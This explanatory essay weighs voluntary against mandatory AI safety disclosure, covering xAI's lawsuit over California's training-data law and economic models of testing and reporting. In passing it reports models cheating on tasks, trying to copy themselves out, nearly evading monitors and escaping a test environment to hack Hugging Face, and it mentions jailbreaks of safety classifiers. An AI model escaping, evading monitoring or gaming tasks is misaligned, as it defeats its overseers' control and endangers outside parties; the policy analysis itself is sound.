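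The second argument is based on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak. xAI says California is forcing it to speak about how it builds its models. Courts apply one of three tests to such rules. Under strict scrutiny, which xAI wants, the state must show that it has a compelling interest and that the rule is narrowly designed to serve it. Under the intermediate test, the rule must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary. The most lenient test covers factual, uncontroversial information about products, and California says it applies here.

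xAI's third argument is that the law is too vague, since it does not define "dataset" or say how detailed a high-level summary must be.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026 to block the law while the case continues. He treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose between models. A buyer might want to know whether a model was trained on medical data before relying on it for medical questions. He applied the intermediate test and found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, although it had a "distinct possibility" of doing so. He found it hard to believe that no consumer could use the information, but left open whether later evidence would show that such summaries have little value. On the vagueness claim, he noted that xAI had used the word "dataset" with ease throughout its complaint. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency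 Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. California's attorney general told the court that the summaries are "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The state's lawyers also said that xAI had not identified a single trade secret it would have to publish. xAI replied that even a partial account of its sources could tip off rivals. When the court heard the case on 18 November, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, so developers must still post their summaries.

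For safety information, the speech argument matters more than the property argument. A developer can claim a taking only if the information is a valuable secret, and a count of incidents would rarely qualify. But a company can object to compelled speech whatever the state wants it to say. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports fears that a broad ruling for xAI would endanger the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. Even the intermediate test would give companies firmer grounds to sue and could delay new laws. Two opponents of the suit told Transformer they thought xAI would probably lose.

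The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) supports the law and asks for a relaxed test wherever a law gives people accurate information about a product. On a similar question about climate reports, the Ninth Circuit recently let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked rules on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. The court might also uphold parts of an AI disclosure law and block others.

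### Safety evaluations

A safety evaluation's method includes the questions, the scoring rules and any techniques the testers used to get past the model's refusals. The result can range from a one-line judgement to a full transcript of the model's answers.

A rival gains little from a summary of test results. In the filing defending the secrecy of its data, xAI says customers care far more about how a model performs, and points to a model card where it published tests of political bias and of whether the model gives wrong answers when asked to. Developers also routinely publish scores on hard programming and research tasks when they release a model. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic disclosed a large jump in hacking ability in its Mythos model before releasing it. Competitors can learn what is coming from an unreleased model's results, but that advantage disappears on release.

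Methods are worth more, because good tests take experts a long time to write. Companies also have a scientific reason to keep the test questions private. Questions published online can end up in training data, and a later model may then score well from memory.

Some results are dangerous to publish because they contain harmful information. Suppose biologists test whether a model can help a novice grow a dangerous virus, and the model corrects the novice's mistakes at two of ten stages. Publishing that finding would tell an attacker little more than that the model is worth trying, but publishing a transcript would give the attacker the corrections. If a model discovers a flaw in hospital software during a cybersecurity test, a published description of the flaw shows criminals a way in until someone repairs it.

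A government can use the same details in confidence. Its scientists can repeat the biology test, and its security staff can warn the software's maker. Anthropic and OpenAI have given the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation access to unpublished versions of their classifiers, which screen a model's inputs and outputs for dangerous content. Charnock and colleagues report that the government testers found several ways past the classifiers, including a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. The companies used the findings to strengthen their defences. Publishing the findings before then would have helped anyone who wanted to misuse the models.

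Proprietary cost falls on the company, but if a published test helps someone make a weapon, the victims are mostly outsiders. The public therefore has its own interest in keeping the details of such a test secret. That interest does not justify hiding the fact that the test took place or its general result, or withholding the details from a government that can keep them secret. A developer can also cite danger to hide a result that is merely embarrassing, and outsiders who cannot see the details cannot tell whether it has done so.

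Litigants may want the results too. If a model causes a kind of harm that an earlier test revealed, the result is evidence that the developer knew of the danger.

A developer with a bad result can also stay silent without revealing it, because outsiders often don't know whether it ran the test. Dye's model, in which doubt about what a firm knows protects firms with bad news, fits this case well. Suppose that 20 of 100 models have some dangerous ability, and that developers test 50 of them, chosen at random. They find 10 dangerous models and 40 safe ones, and publish only the safe results. That leaves 60 models with no published result, of which 20 are dangerous, so an outsider who sees no result should raise the estimated chance of danger only from 20% to 33%. If developers had tested 90 of the models, the figure would be 71%, and if they had tested all of them, every model without a published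 result would be dangerous.

These numbers are invented and rest on the assumptions that tests are accurate and that developers of safe models always publish. In practice, a developer may have run a weak version of a test, which makes silence even harder to interpret. Developers can also choose not to test at all. Charnock and colleagues relay a concern from METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, that pressure to publish information about internal governance could discourage companies from examining their own practices closely. Silence about training details is less ambiguous, because a developer presumably knows what data it used.

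### Incident data

Rivals can do little with a company's record of incidents except mention it to customers. They might also benefit from it without harming that company, because an attack on one developer's model may also work on another's.

The main risks of disclosure for the developer are legal and reputational. People who say a model harmed them have a stronger case if they can show that the developer had seen the same problem before. A record of near misses could supply that proof, and outsiders may have no other way to learn about them because nobody was hurt. The size of this legal risk is uncertain. Disclosure can also bring bad publicity, because a developer that reports ten incidents can look worse than one that reports none, even if the second never looked for any.

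A report can also help attackers if it explains how someone defeated a safeguard, but it helps them much less once the developer has fixed the weakness. A short delay before publication would often be enough. Some details should stay private for longer, such as users' conversations or the name of a hospital that is still repairing its network. The developer can remove these and still publish the type of incident, its severity and the company's response.

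Governments need incident data because testing before release cannot catch everything. Bommasani and colleagues argue that even perfectly designed safety policies would not prevent every serious harm, and that reports of harm would help governments use and update their existing powers. For models used inside a company, Charnock and colleagues want outsiders to know about recent cases in which a model seriously cheated on its tasks, or tried to run without authorization or copy itself out of the company's systems.

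Outsiders can't always tell whether a developer has incidents to report. A developer may not notice when a criminal uses its model to plan a fraud, so one that reports no incidents may have had none, missed them or concealed them. There is less doubt about a company with hundreds of millions of users, because it would be strange if nothing had gone wrong.

### An item-by-item test of internal deployment

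Charnock and colleagues apply this kind of analysis to models that do sensitive work inside a developer, such as AI research, writing training data or maintaining the company's core computer systems. They include models that the public can also use. Secrecy matters more for internal models than for released ones because outsiders cannot try internal models themselves. For each of four categories of information, the researchers consider the benefits and risks of disclosure and how to reduce those risks.

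The first category is what the models can do. Outsiders would learn how a developer's internal models relate to its public ones, how they score on tests of programming and AI research, and where they are far ahead. The developer could tell regulators immediately which family a new model belongs to and tell the public after a short delay.

The researchers want to know how the models are used, specifically which tasks they perform, how long they work without human direction, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. The answers could show competitors where a company has automated its work, so the researchers propose that companies publish a general description and give the details to trusted outsiders. They concede that confidentiality cannot solve every problem. A regulator who learns in private that a company lets models work for days with little supervision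 may still object.

Attackers stand to gain most from information about safety mitigations, such as systems that monitor a model's actions. Charnock and colleagues distinguish between training a model to behave well, which a company can usually describe safely, and the safeguards that catch particular violations. A published description of a monitoring system could help a hacker or a misaligned model evade it. But outside experts who see the system can also improve it. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses.

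Disclosing information about governance, such as who may use the models and which uses the company forbids, mostly threatens a company's reputation. The researchers also worry that a company could point to a competitor with weaker rules to argue that its own are good enough. OpenAI has already published an account of its internal monitoring and its policy for employees who want to raise concerns, so some openness is possible.

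If a company will not answer every question, Charnock and colleagues would start with four: what worrying behaviour it watches for and how it would respond, where its internal models are well ahead of its public ones, what safeguards it has in place, and how much of the training process human experts review. They recommend an update every 90 days, or sooner if the company's use of its models changes significantly.

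They do not measure how much staff time such reports would take. They expect most of the work to come at the start, because developers that already produce system cards and test results can draw on them, as well as on the confidential summaries that state law requires. Paperwork is therefore a weak reason for a large developer not to disclose safety information.

Their view that most of the risks are manageable is convincing for trade secrets and security, where delay, summaries and confidential reports directly reduce the harm. It is less convincing for embarrassing facts. They are right that finding a problem early is in a developer's own interest, but the developer could fix it without telling anyone.

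The table compares how the reasons for secrecy, and the needs of outsiders, differ between the three kinds of information.

| | Training details | Safety evaluations | Incident data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to rivals | High for specific sources and methods, low for general summaries | Low for results, higher for test methods | Low |
| Use to litigants | High where copyright is in dispute | Evidence that the developer knew of a danger | Evidence that the developer had seen the problem before |
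| Use to attackers | Usually low | High for some biology and cybersecurity details | High until the developer fixes the weakness |
| Who needs it | Copyright owners, customers, researchers tracing faults | Governments, customers, outside experts | Governments, other developers, people at risk |
| Can outsiders tell that the developer has it? | Yes | Often not | Not always |

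## The case that voluntary reporting is enough

Supporters of voluntary reporting think that developers already have good reasons to share what they know about safety, and that a legal duty could leave outsiders knowing less. Some want voluntary reports instead of a law. Others accept a law for the most serious events but want reporting on everything else to stay voluntary.

### Who holds this view

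President Donald Trump has come close to saying that voluntary measures can replace a law. On 29 September 2026 he signed an accord with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised to adopt "robust internal controls", have an independent external auditor assess them, and set up a board committee to read the auditors' findings. "I think I'm seeing tremendous self-policing," Trump told reporters, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, notes that nobody announced a way to enforce the promises, which Trump called "morally binding". Trump also said that the models are so complex that outsiders find them very hard to inspect, which he gave as a practical reason for leaving the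 work to the companies.

Under these terms the auditors report to each company's board, so the public may never see what they find. The signatories also left open the possibility of a law, writing that over time it may "make sense to codify these steps". Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord a start.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is friendly to this approach. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation, though he says it leaves questions unanswered. But Londono does not support every voluntary scheme. He complained that the White House had not settled what a federal testing scheme was meant to achieve, in a comment which the institute headlined *Voluntary, Unpublished AI Testing Framework Won't Reassure Anyone*.

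In August 2025, while California's legislature was considering SB 53, OpenAI proposed that voluntary agreements it had signed should count as compliance with state law. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs, asked Governor Gavin Newsom to accept either a signature on the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Lehane argued that federal testers have secret information and national security expertise that states lack. The next day, OpenAI (2025) warned that a patchwork of state rules "could slow innovation without improving safety".

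Of the two options, the European code helps companies comply with a binding law, while an agreement with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is voluntary. A developer that chose the federal agreement could have satisfied California with tests whose results only the federal government saw.

OpenAI has since changed its position, and in August 2026 it asked California for tougher rules (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares recent statements by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and finds the leading companies increasingly vocal about the need to regulate frontier AI. So by the end of 2026, the companies that would benefit most from voluntary reporting were no longer its main defenders, although they may still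 want laws that require little of them.

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry group, accepts that a law may require developers to report serious incidents, but argues that near misses and early warnings should be reported through voluntary channels (*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, 2026).

### Customers, staff and insurers

The commercial argument is that customers, researchers and insurers favor developers that can show their models are safe. A bank that builds its customer service on a model will lose money if the model leaks account details, so it has reason to ask for test results before it signs a contract. Skilled researchers can leave a developer they think is careless. An insurer that covers a developer against lawsuits will want to know how likely the developer's models are to cause harm. Anthropic warned investors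 of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in the prospectus for its stock market listing, Duball reports, and an insurer covering such claims would presumably ask what the company's tests had found.

However, all of these people can ask in private, as lenders do when they want a private firm's accounts. They also ask about risks to themselves. The bank cares whether the model leaks its records, but has much less reason to care whether the model could help someone make a pathogen.

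Companies do not always act on their employees' concerns either. Duball cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI ignored employees' concerns about the security of its models months before two of the models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Executives had pressed for faster testing.

### What developers did before the law

Supporters of voluntary reporting can point out that developers were publishing safety information well before any state required it. Anthropic released its first Responsible Scaling Policy two years before California enacted SB 53. Even the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, acknowledged the earlier efforts. A California State Senate press release credits several of the state's developers with "industry-leading safety practices" and says that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments". If the best companies were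 already doing what the law requires, the law arguably added little. Wiener instead concluded that a law would hold every developer to the same standard.

This openness may not have been entirely spontaneous. The Biden administration negotiated safety commitments with the leading companies in July 2023, and developers knew that governments were considering laws. A company may publish a safety policy partly to show that a legal requirement is unnecessary. We therefore can't infer much from the record about what developers would publish if they were sure no law was coming.

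The Hugging Face attack is one of the better examples in favor of voluntary reporting. OpenAI disclosed it although it fell outside California's reporting rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days. Voluntary disclosure thus gave the public information that the law would not have required. But Hugging Face was bound to know that someone had attacked it, so OpenAI could not count on keeping the attack secret. OpenAI then asked California to require developers to monitor their models for such events.

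### Speed

A legislature can take years to agree on a rule, while models change every few months. When the White House announced the 2023 commitments, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, said that voluntary commitments "can be created and refined much faster" than laws (ITIF, *Starting With Private Sector Commitments*, 2023). In September 2026, for example, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that advances in AI had "rendered obsolete" the legislative ideas of an earlier House task force on the technology, Duball reports.

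Anthropic can revise its Responsible Scaling Policy without waiting for a legislative vote, whereas a detailed statute might have locked in the tests that seemed sensible in 2023. The company also uses the policy to set out what it considers best practice, even where that goes beyond or differs from what regulations require.

But a company can use the same freedom to drop a test that its latest model would fail. A law also doesn't have to fix the details. Anthropic, for instance, set its own risk levels in its framework for complying with SB 53. The argument from speed is a good reason not to write particular tests into a statute, but a much weaker reason not to require developers to publish whatever tests they use.

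### Candour

People speak more freely about mistakes when nobody can punish them for it, which is why American aviation lets pilots report errors in confidence. The Frontier Model Forum applies this idea to AI. It distinguishes information sharing, a continuing exchange between companies, researchers and governments, from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies an authority of a particular event. Sharing depends on trust, and the Forum thinks its value "erodes quickly" if companies fear penalties, lawsuits or the loss of a competitive advantage.

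The Forum recommends that taking part in a sharing scheme should not trigger legal duties to report, because those duties could delay warnings that other developers would benefit from hearing quickly. For example, if an engineer noticed that a model had almost got past the software that monitors it, the company's lawyers might advise the engineer to say nothing until they had studied the rules. The Forum also warns that a broad definition of an incident would bury serious reports among trivial ones, and that short deadlines can produce reports from companies that have not yet worked out what went wrong.

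The Forum has run such a scheme since March 2025. Its six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models' safeguards, attempts to break into or manipulate the models, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. A company may use the information it receives only to make AI safer or more secure, so it cannot use a rival's warning to develop product features. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks in the first year, and that the Forum used the agreement to develop guidance on requests that could serve either legitimate research or an attack.

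The Forum says this information sharing led to concrete improvements, but it does not say how many exchanges took place or describe a particular fix, so the evidence is weak. The evidence also concerns confidential exchanges between six companies, and a developer that tells a rival about a new jailbreak under a legal agreement may be much less frank in a system card, which journalists and plaintiffs' lawyers can also read.

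The bigger difficulty with this argument is that candour depends on protection from punishment, which a law can provide. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt and Brass) describes how reporting could work with or without a law. In a voluntary scheme, developers could remove their names from damaging reports. They could also pay a deposit and get it back gradually as long as they took part in good faith. Under a law, a safe harbour could shield developers from liability for what they report, with penalties only for careless or deliberate misreporting. However, a safe harbour may weaken the claims of people whom the model harmed.

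Near misses are the strongest case for voluntary reporting because a duty to report them would be unusually hard to enforce. A hospital will notice if it loses its records to an attack, but when a model nearly causes such an attack, the developer may be the only one who knows. An authority can hardly punish a company for hiding an event that nobody else has heard of, so it would depend on the company's goodwill even if the law required reporting.

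### How a duty to disclose can discourage testing

The strongest theoretical argument for voluntary reporting is that if a law makes companies publish whatever their tests find, they can avoid publishing bad news by not testing. This argument goes back to Matthews and Postlewaite's *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (working paper, 1984; revised in the *RAND Journal of Economics*, 1985).

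Suppose 100 developers each have one model, which is equally likely to be safe or dangerous to the customers who use it. Customers would pay 100 for a model they knew to be safe, 20 for one they knew to be dangerous, and 60, the average, for one they knew nothing about. A test costs 10 and always gives the right answer.

Suppose first that the law requires developers to publish their results and reliably catches those that hide them. A developer that doesn't test has nothing to publish, and customers believe it when it says so and pay 60. A developer that tests receives 100 half the time and 20 the other half, an average of 60, but the test costs 10, so it keeps only 50 on average. So no developer tests, and nobody learns which models are dangerous.

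Without the duty, customers would again pay 60 for any model if no developer tested. But a single developer could then gain by testing. It would publish a good result and receive 100, or stay silent about a bad one and still receive 60. That averages 80, or 70 after paying for the test, which beats 60. Other developers reason the same way and test too. Customers come to realize that anyone with a good result would have published it, so they take silence as a sign of danger and pay only 20. A developer that skips the test now gets 20, while one that tests can expect 50 after paying for the test. All 100 developers therefore test, and customers can tell the safe models from the dangerous ones without any law.

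The developers in this example earn more under the duty to disclose, 60 instead of 50, because it spares them the cost of testing. The argument is therefore about what outsiders learn, and it doesn't support the complaint that disclosure laws burden business.

Matthews and Postlewaite assumed that testing is free. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) lets its cost vary from firm to firm, so customers cannot tell whether a silent firm is hiding a bad result or never tested. Suppose the test costs 10 for 50 developers and 60 for another 50. Without a duty to disclose, only the 50 with cheap tests use them. About 25 find that their models are safe and publish. The other 25 get bad results and stay silent, as do the 50 developers that never tested. Of these 75 silent developers' models, 25 are safe and 50 are dangerous, so customers pay about 47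 for each. They therefore pay far too much for the models whose developers know they are dangerous and too little for the untested ones, which are worth 60 on average.

This is Dye's result again, except that the number of firms holding evidence now depends on the disclosure rule. In this example, voluntary reporting produces 25 good results, whereas no firm would have tested under a duty to disclose. But no bad results are published under voluntary reporting.

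Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. A duty to disclose reveals bad results and spares untested products from unfair suspicion. Voluntary disclosure leads more firms to test, which reveals more good results. They could not find a simple condition that determines which rule is better.

For AI, whether a duty to disclose is better than voluntary reporting depends heavily on why developers test. In the example, they test only to impress customers, so a duty stops all testing. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, firms also test because knowing the risk helps them set a better price, and some still test under a duty. AI developers also test to find faults they can fix before release. If the 50 developers with cheap tests would run them anyway, a duty would be clearly better, because it would reveal about 25 safe models and 25 dangerous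 ones, while voluntary reporting would reveal only the safe ones.

Polinsky and Shavell also assume that a product harms the people who buy it, so buyers pay less for a risky one. If a model endangers strangers instead, its customers may pay the same whatever a test would show. In that case the developer loses no sales by staying silent, and it has no commercial reason to test, whether or not disclosure is mandatory. This seriously limits the argument, because the tests that matter most to governments, such as those for help with biological weapons, concern harm to strangers.

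Strict liability would also change the result, because a firm would pay for the harm its product causes no matter how careful it was. Buyers who are sure of full compensation don't need to know the risk, and Polinsky and Shavell find that the two disclosure rules then work equally well. Firms still have a reason to test, because they want to set prices that reflect what the harm will cost them. Someone who opposes disclosure laws could therefore support strict liability instead. But compensation works only if the company can pay it, and no company could compensate the victims of a pandemic.

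### Requiring tests as well

The obvious reply is to require developers to test as well as publish. Polinsky and Shavell agree that if a government could perfectly control how much firms test, it should also make them disclose the results. In the example, requiring all 100 developers to test and publish would reveal all 50 dangerous models.

A mandatory rule would also raise the total cost of testing from 500, when only the 50 developers with cheap tests use them, to 3,500, when everyone must test. The extra 3,000 comes to 60 for each dangerous model that the public learns about. The rule is worth having if publishing each bad result prevents more than 60 worth of harm, which it almost certainly would for a model that could help someone start an epidemic, but not for one that sometimes gives poor recipes. A regulator could exempt developers whose tests cost too much, but Polinsky and Shavell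 point out that it cannot easily observe those costs.

Requiring developers to say whether they had tested, while letting them withhold the result, would not be enough either. If a developer said it had tested but withheld the result, others would infer that the result was bad. Developers would foresee this and again do better by not testing.

The regulator also has to know which tests to require. Polinsky and Shavell note that American bicycle makers must test their brakes with a 150-pound rider but don't have to try a heavier rider or check how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must expose a mattress to a flame for 30 minutes but don't have to measure how toxic the smoke is. Regulators will probably leave larger gaps for AI models, whose abilities can surprise even the people who trained them. A developer could pass an outdated test and publish the result as proof of safety.

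Letting a company choose its own test has drawbacks. *Test Design* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) shows that sellers who choose what buyers learn are likely to settle on simple pass/fail tests, and that a planner acting for society could do better by raising the standard for a pass. Minimum requirements can therefore make tests more informative, as long as someone keeps the requirements up to date.

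A government might also enforce a disclosure duty less strictly. *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2017) models a firm that risks a fine if it hides a bad result. Stricter enforcement reduces hiding but also discourages the firm from looking for information, so the best policy may not eliminate hiding. For AI, this favours strict rules on tests that developers would run anyway and some leniency for exploratory research, which developers might avoid for fear of having to publish the results.

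### Facts on which the case depends

Much of the case for voluntary reporting would still hold if some developers published little, as long as they lost business for it. Customers would have to notice that a system card was late or no longer included a section, and switch to another developer. Otherwise, developers would not face the pressure to test and publish that the theory relies on.

To be enough, voluntary reports would also have to include bad news. Theory predicts that developers will publish plenty of favourable results without a law, so a long system card full of passed tests is no evidence that voluntary reporting works. Better evidence would be a developer publishing a damaging result that nobody else was about to reveal, especially while racing a competitor to release a model.

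It should also be possible to check whether mandatory disclosure discourages testing. If it does, developers will have run fewer or weaker tests for dangerous abilities since California, New York and Illinois began to require disclosure. If they test as much as before, they probably had their own reasons for testing, and the public would lose little information by requiring them to publish.

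## The case that the law must require disclosure

Most supporters of mandatory disclosure accept that customers and investors reward some openness, but they think these rewards are weakest where outsiders have the most to lose.

### Who holds this view

California's legislature took this position in 2025 when it passed SB 53. In the law's opening findings (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), legislators acknowledged that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily. But they found that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient", and concluded that the public and the government needed mandatory, standardized reports.

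The findings draw on the report that California's governor requested. Bommasani and colleagues endorse no particular bill in it, but they recommend that policymakers require companies to publish information and then have others verify it. They usually prefer public disclosure to confidential filings because journalists, academics and ordinary citizens are often the first to notice that a technology is doing harm.

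Writing for the Institute for Law and AI, a research organization, Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that incident reports in particular should be required. They point out that companies know far more than governments about how their models behave and may be reluctant to share the worst of it. Reports of real events would also help settle disagreements about how dangerous the technology is.

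Some developers have also come to support legal disclosure duties. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (July 2025) proposed a disclosure law for the largest AI companies. It suggested covering companies with more than about $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual research or capital spending, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*. These companies would have to publish a safety framework and system cards, and protect employees who report safety concerns. In September 2025, Anthropic became the first large AI company to back SB 53, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. OpenAI, which had wanted voluntary agreements to count as compliance, asked California for tougher rules a year later.

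A company's support for a disclosure law is weak evidence that the law is good for the public. Anthropic already published most of what SB 53 requires, so the law required little more of it while binding its competitors. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007), a study of eighteen disclosure policies, notes that companies may favour such rules to keep out new competitors, head off stricter regulation or avoid a patchwork of state laws. Still, it is hard to argue that the rules are unbearable when companies subject to them ask for more.

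### Risks to people outside the sale

Unravelling depends on buyers paying less when a company stays silent, and they have little reason to pay less if the danger is to other people. Economists call such a risk a negative externality, a cost that falls on people outside the transaction and so is not reflected in the price.

Suppose a developer finds that its safeguards against biological misuse are weaker than it thought. Publishing a summary, without details that would help an attacker, would cost it $3 million in staff time, legal advice and lost business, and bring in an extra $1 million from customers and investors who value openness. The developer would lose $2 million overall, so it doesn't publish. But if the summary led governments and other laboratories to take precautions that cut the chance of a $100 billion epidemic by one in 10,000, publishing would be worth $10 million to outsiders.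 The total benefit would be $11 million, for a cost of $3 million.

A law can change the developer's decision by penalizing silence. The expected penalty would have to exceed the $2 million the developer saves by staying silent. If the authorities discovered only one hidden result in five, the fine would have to exceed $10 million.

These figures are invented, and different ones could reverse the conclusion. If publication cut the chance of the epidemic by only one in a million, outsiders would gain $100,000 and the report would not be worth its cost. The argument therefore supports a duty to disclose information about large harms to outsiders, but not a duty to disclose everything.

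Reporting may also cost less than in the example, because developers already have much of the information. Bommasani and colleagues add that governments can avoid asking for the same information twice. SB 53, for instance, lets a developer put the required information in its system card. It also exempts small companies from the heaviest duties.

Bommasani and colleagues also draw on the history of the oil and tobacco industries. Researchers at ExxonMobil forecast global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company publicly described such forecasts as uncertain. The harm fell mostly on people who weren't its customers, so its customers had little reason to pay more for petrol from a franker company. Tobacco companies hid research on a danger to their own customers, so the externality argument doesn't explain their conduct. They misled smokers by funding work that cast doubt on the evidence.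 The unravelling model doesn't cover this, because it assumes that a seller can stay silent but cannot lie. Both industries are notorious, so these cases show that companies can hide serious risks for decades, but not how often this happens.

### Benefits to other developers

A company may also disclose too little because its competitors would share the benefit. *Forcing Firms to Talk* (Admati and Pfleiderer, 2000) models this problem for financial information. One firm's accounts help investors value similar firms, including new ones about to sell shares. Pfleiderer explains the publishing firm's position in Stanford Graduate School of Business's *Corporate Disclosure*: "I don't get paid for the benefit I'm creating for someone else."

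Suppose six AI developers each know of a different way to defeat a model's safeguards. Publishing a report would cost a developer $3 million, and each report would be worth $1 million to each of the six, including its publisher. Each developer would lose $2 million by publishing, whatever the others did, so none would publish. If all six had to publish, each would spend $3 million and receive $6 million in benefits, a net gain of $3 million. A developer might therefore sincerely want a law that requires reports it would not publish voluntarily. Many European firms seem to want the same kind of law for their accounts.

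Developers could also solve this problem by agreeing to share reports privately, as members of the Frontier Model Forum do. But a private agreement gives them no reason to consider what the information is worth to anyone else.

In Admati and Pfleiderer's model, firms choose how precise their disclosures are, and they often choose a level that is bad for society. A required minimum or a subsidy for disclosure improves matters "sometimes but not always". The right amount of disclosure can change sharply with a small change in its cost or in how closely firms' values are related. Admati and Pfleiderer therefore doubt that one rule could suit every industry, and think it might even be worse than no rule. A law for a few similar AI developers avoids some of this difficulty, but legislators still have to guess at the costs and benefits.

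### Disclosure for people other than investors

Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, wants companies to report to the public as well as to their investors. In *Not Everything is About Investors* (2019), she observes that only the federal securities laws make American companies publish general reports on their business. Congress meant these reports for investors, but regulators, competitors, employees and local communities have long relied on them too. Now that companies can raise enormous sums without having to publish such reports, these groups have lost much of the information they used.

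Reformers proposed general disclosure by corporations in the early twentieth century and again in the 1970s. Both times, the resulting reports were designed for investors, whom lawmakers expected to stand in for the rest of society. Lipton thinks this compromise no longer works, partly because large investors use what they know to push managers to favour them over customers and employees.

People who think companies should serve only their shareholders also have a reason to want wider disclosure. *Corporate Reporting* (Lipton, 2022) describes the theory that companies behave well because misconduct is unprofitable. Regulators fine companies that break the law, customers avoid harmful products, and employees leave for better competitors. But they can respond this way only if they know what the company has done.

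If disclosure is for the public, a company's duty to reveal dangers to the public shouldn't depend on whether it is listed on a stock exchange. Lipton's proposal is hard to limit, since almost any large company affects people who own no shares in it. AI safety laws avoid much of this problem by covering only a few developers and mainly catastrophic risks.

### Promises that a company can withdraw

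Voluntary reporting may also shrink just when outsiders need it most. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it warned that without the law, developers with increasingly powerful models could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. In December 2025 Anthropic added that the law ensures existing commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". The warning is significant because it comes from a developer about its own industry, although Anthropic was also arguing for a rule that would bind its rivals.

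SB 53 lets a developer weaken its safety framework but requires it to publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. The developer keeps most of the flexibility that supporters of voluntary reporting value, and outsiders find out when it makes a material change.

A legal duty to disclose also covers companies that never promised to do so. Without one, a developer that tests its models carefully may publish the results to get credit, but a careless developer has good reason to stay silent. Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* calls the intended result of requiring disclosure a "level playing field".

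It is plausible that the least careful developers disclose least, but the evidence is thin. Bommasani and colleagues cite the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 developers on what they disclosed. The average score was 47% for risks, 31% for measures to reduce them and 15% for what happened after release. These scores show large gaps in voluntary reporting before the state laws, but the index didn't measure how careful each developer was, so it can't show whether the least careful disclosed least. The legislature found some developers' reports inadequate, but its finding doesn't name those developers.

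### Reports that outsiders can compare

Even a long report may be of little use if nobody can compare it with a competitor's. Suppose one developer says its model completed 3 of 20 biology tasks, and another says experts judged its model to be of "limited" help to a novice. A reader cannot tell which model is more dangerous. Fung and colleagues found that comparable measures helped make company accounts and nutrition labels useful, while reports on drinking water often confused people because they lacked such measures.

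However, a government cannot standardize a measure that experts have not agreed on. *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) advises governments to consider other policies when there is no agreed measure. Axios' *Anthropic proposes transparency policy framework* (2025) reported that Anthropic opposes rigid government standards for AI partly because evaluation methods "become outdated within months".

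If the law leaves the content of disclosures entirely to developers, they may produce boilerplate so general that it could describe any company. Some of the training-data summaries that developers posted under California's AB 2013 come close. A law could instead specify the questions and let developers choose their tests. It could require them to report which tests they ran, what result would have delayed release, and what had changed since the last report. Bommasani and colleagues would also have developers report how much time and access outside testers had, whether the developer paid them, and what they were free to disclose.

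Factual questions like these also make a court less likely to strike the law down as compelled speech. A duty to give an opinion on whether a model is safe would be easier to challenge. The appeals court's decision in xAI's case could change which kinds of disclosure a law can require.

### Scrutiny of candid companies

Arnold and Llerena expect that, as long as reporting is voluntary, candid companies will face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. After OpenAI disclosed the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, for example, outside experts asked how easily its models could escape the test environment, what instructions they had received and how quickly the company had noticed. A company that keeps an incident secret does not face such questions about it.

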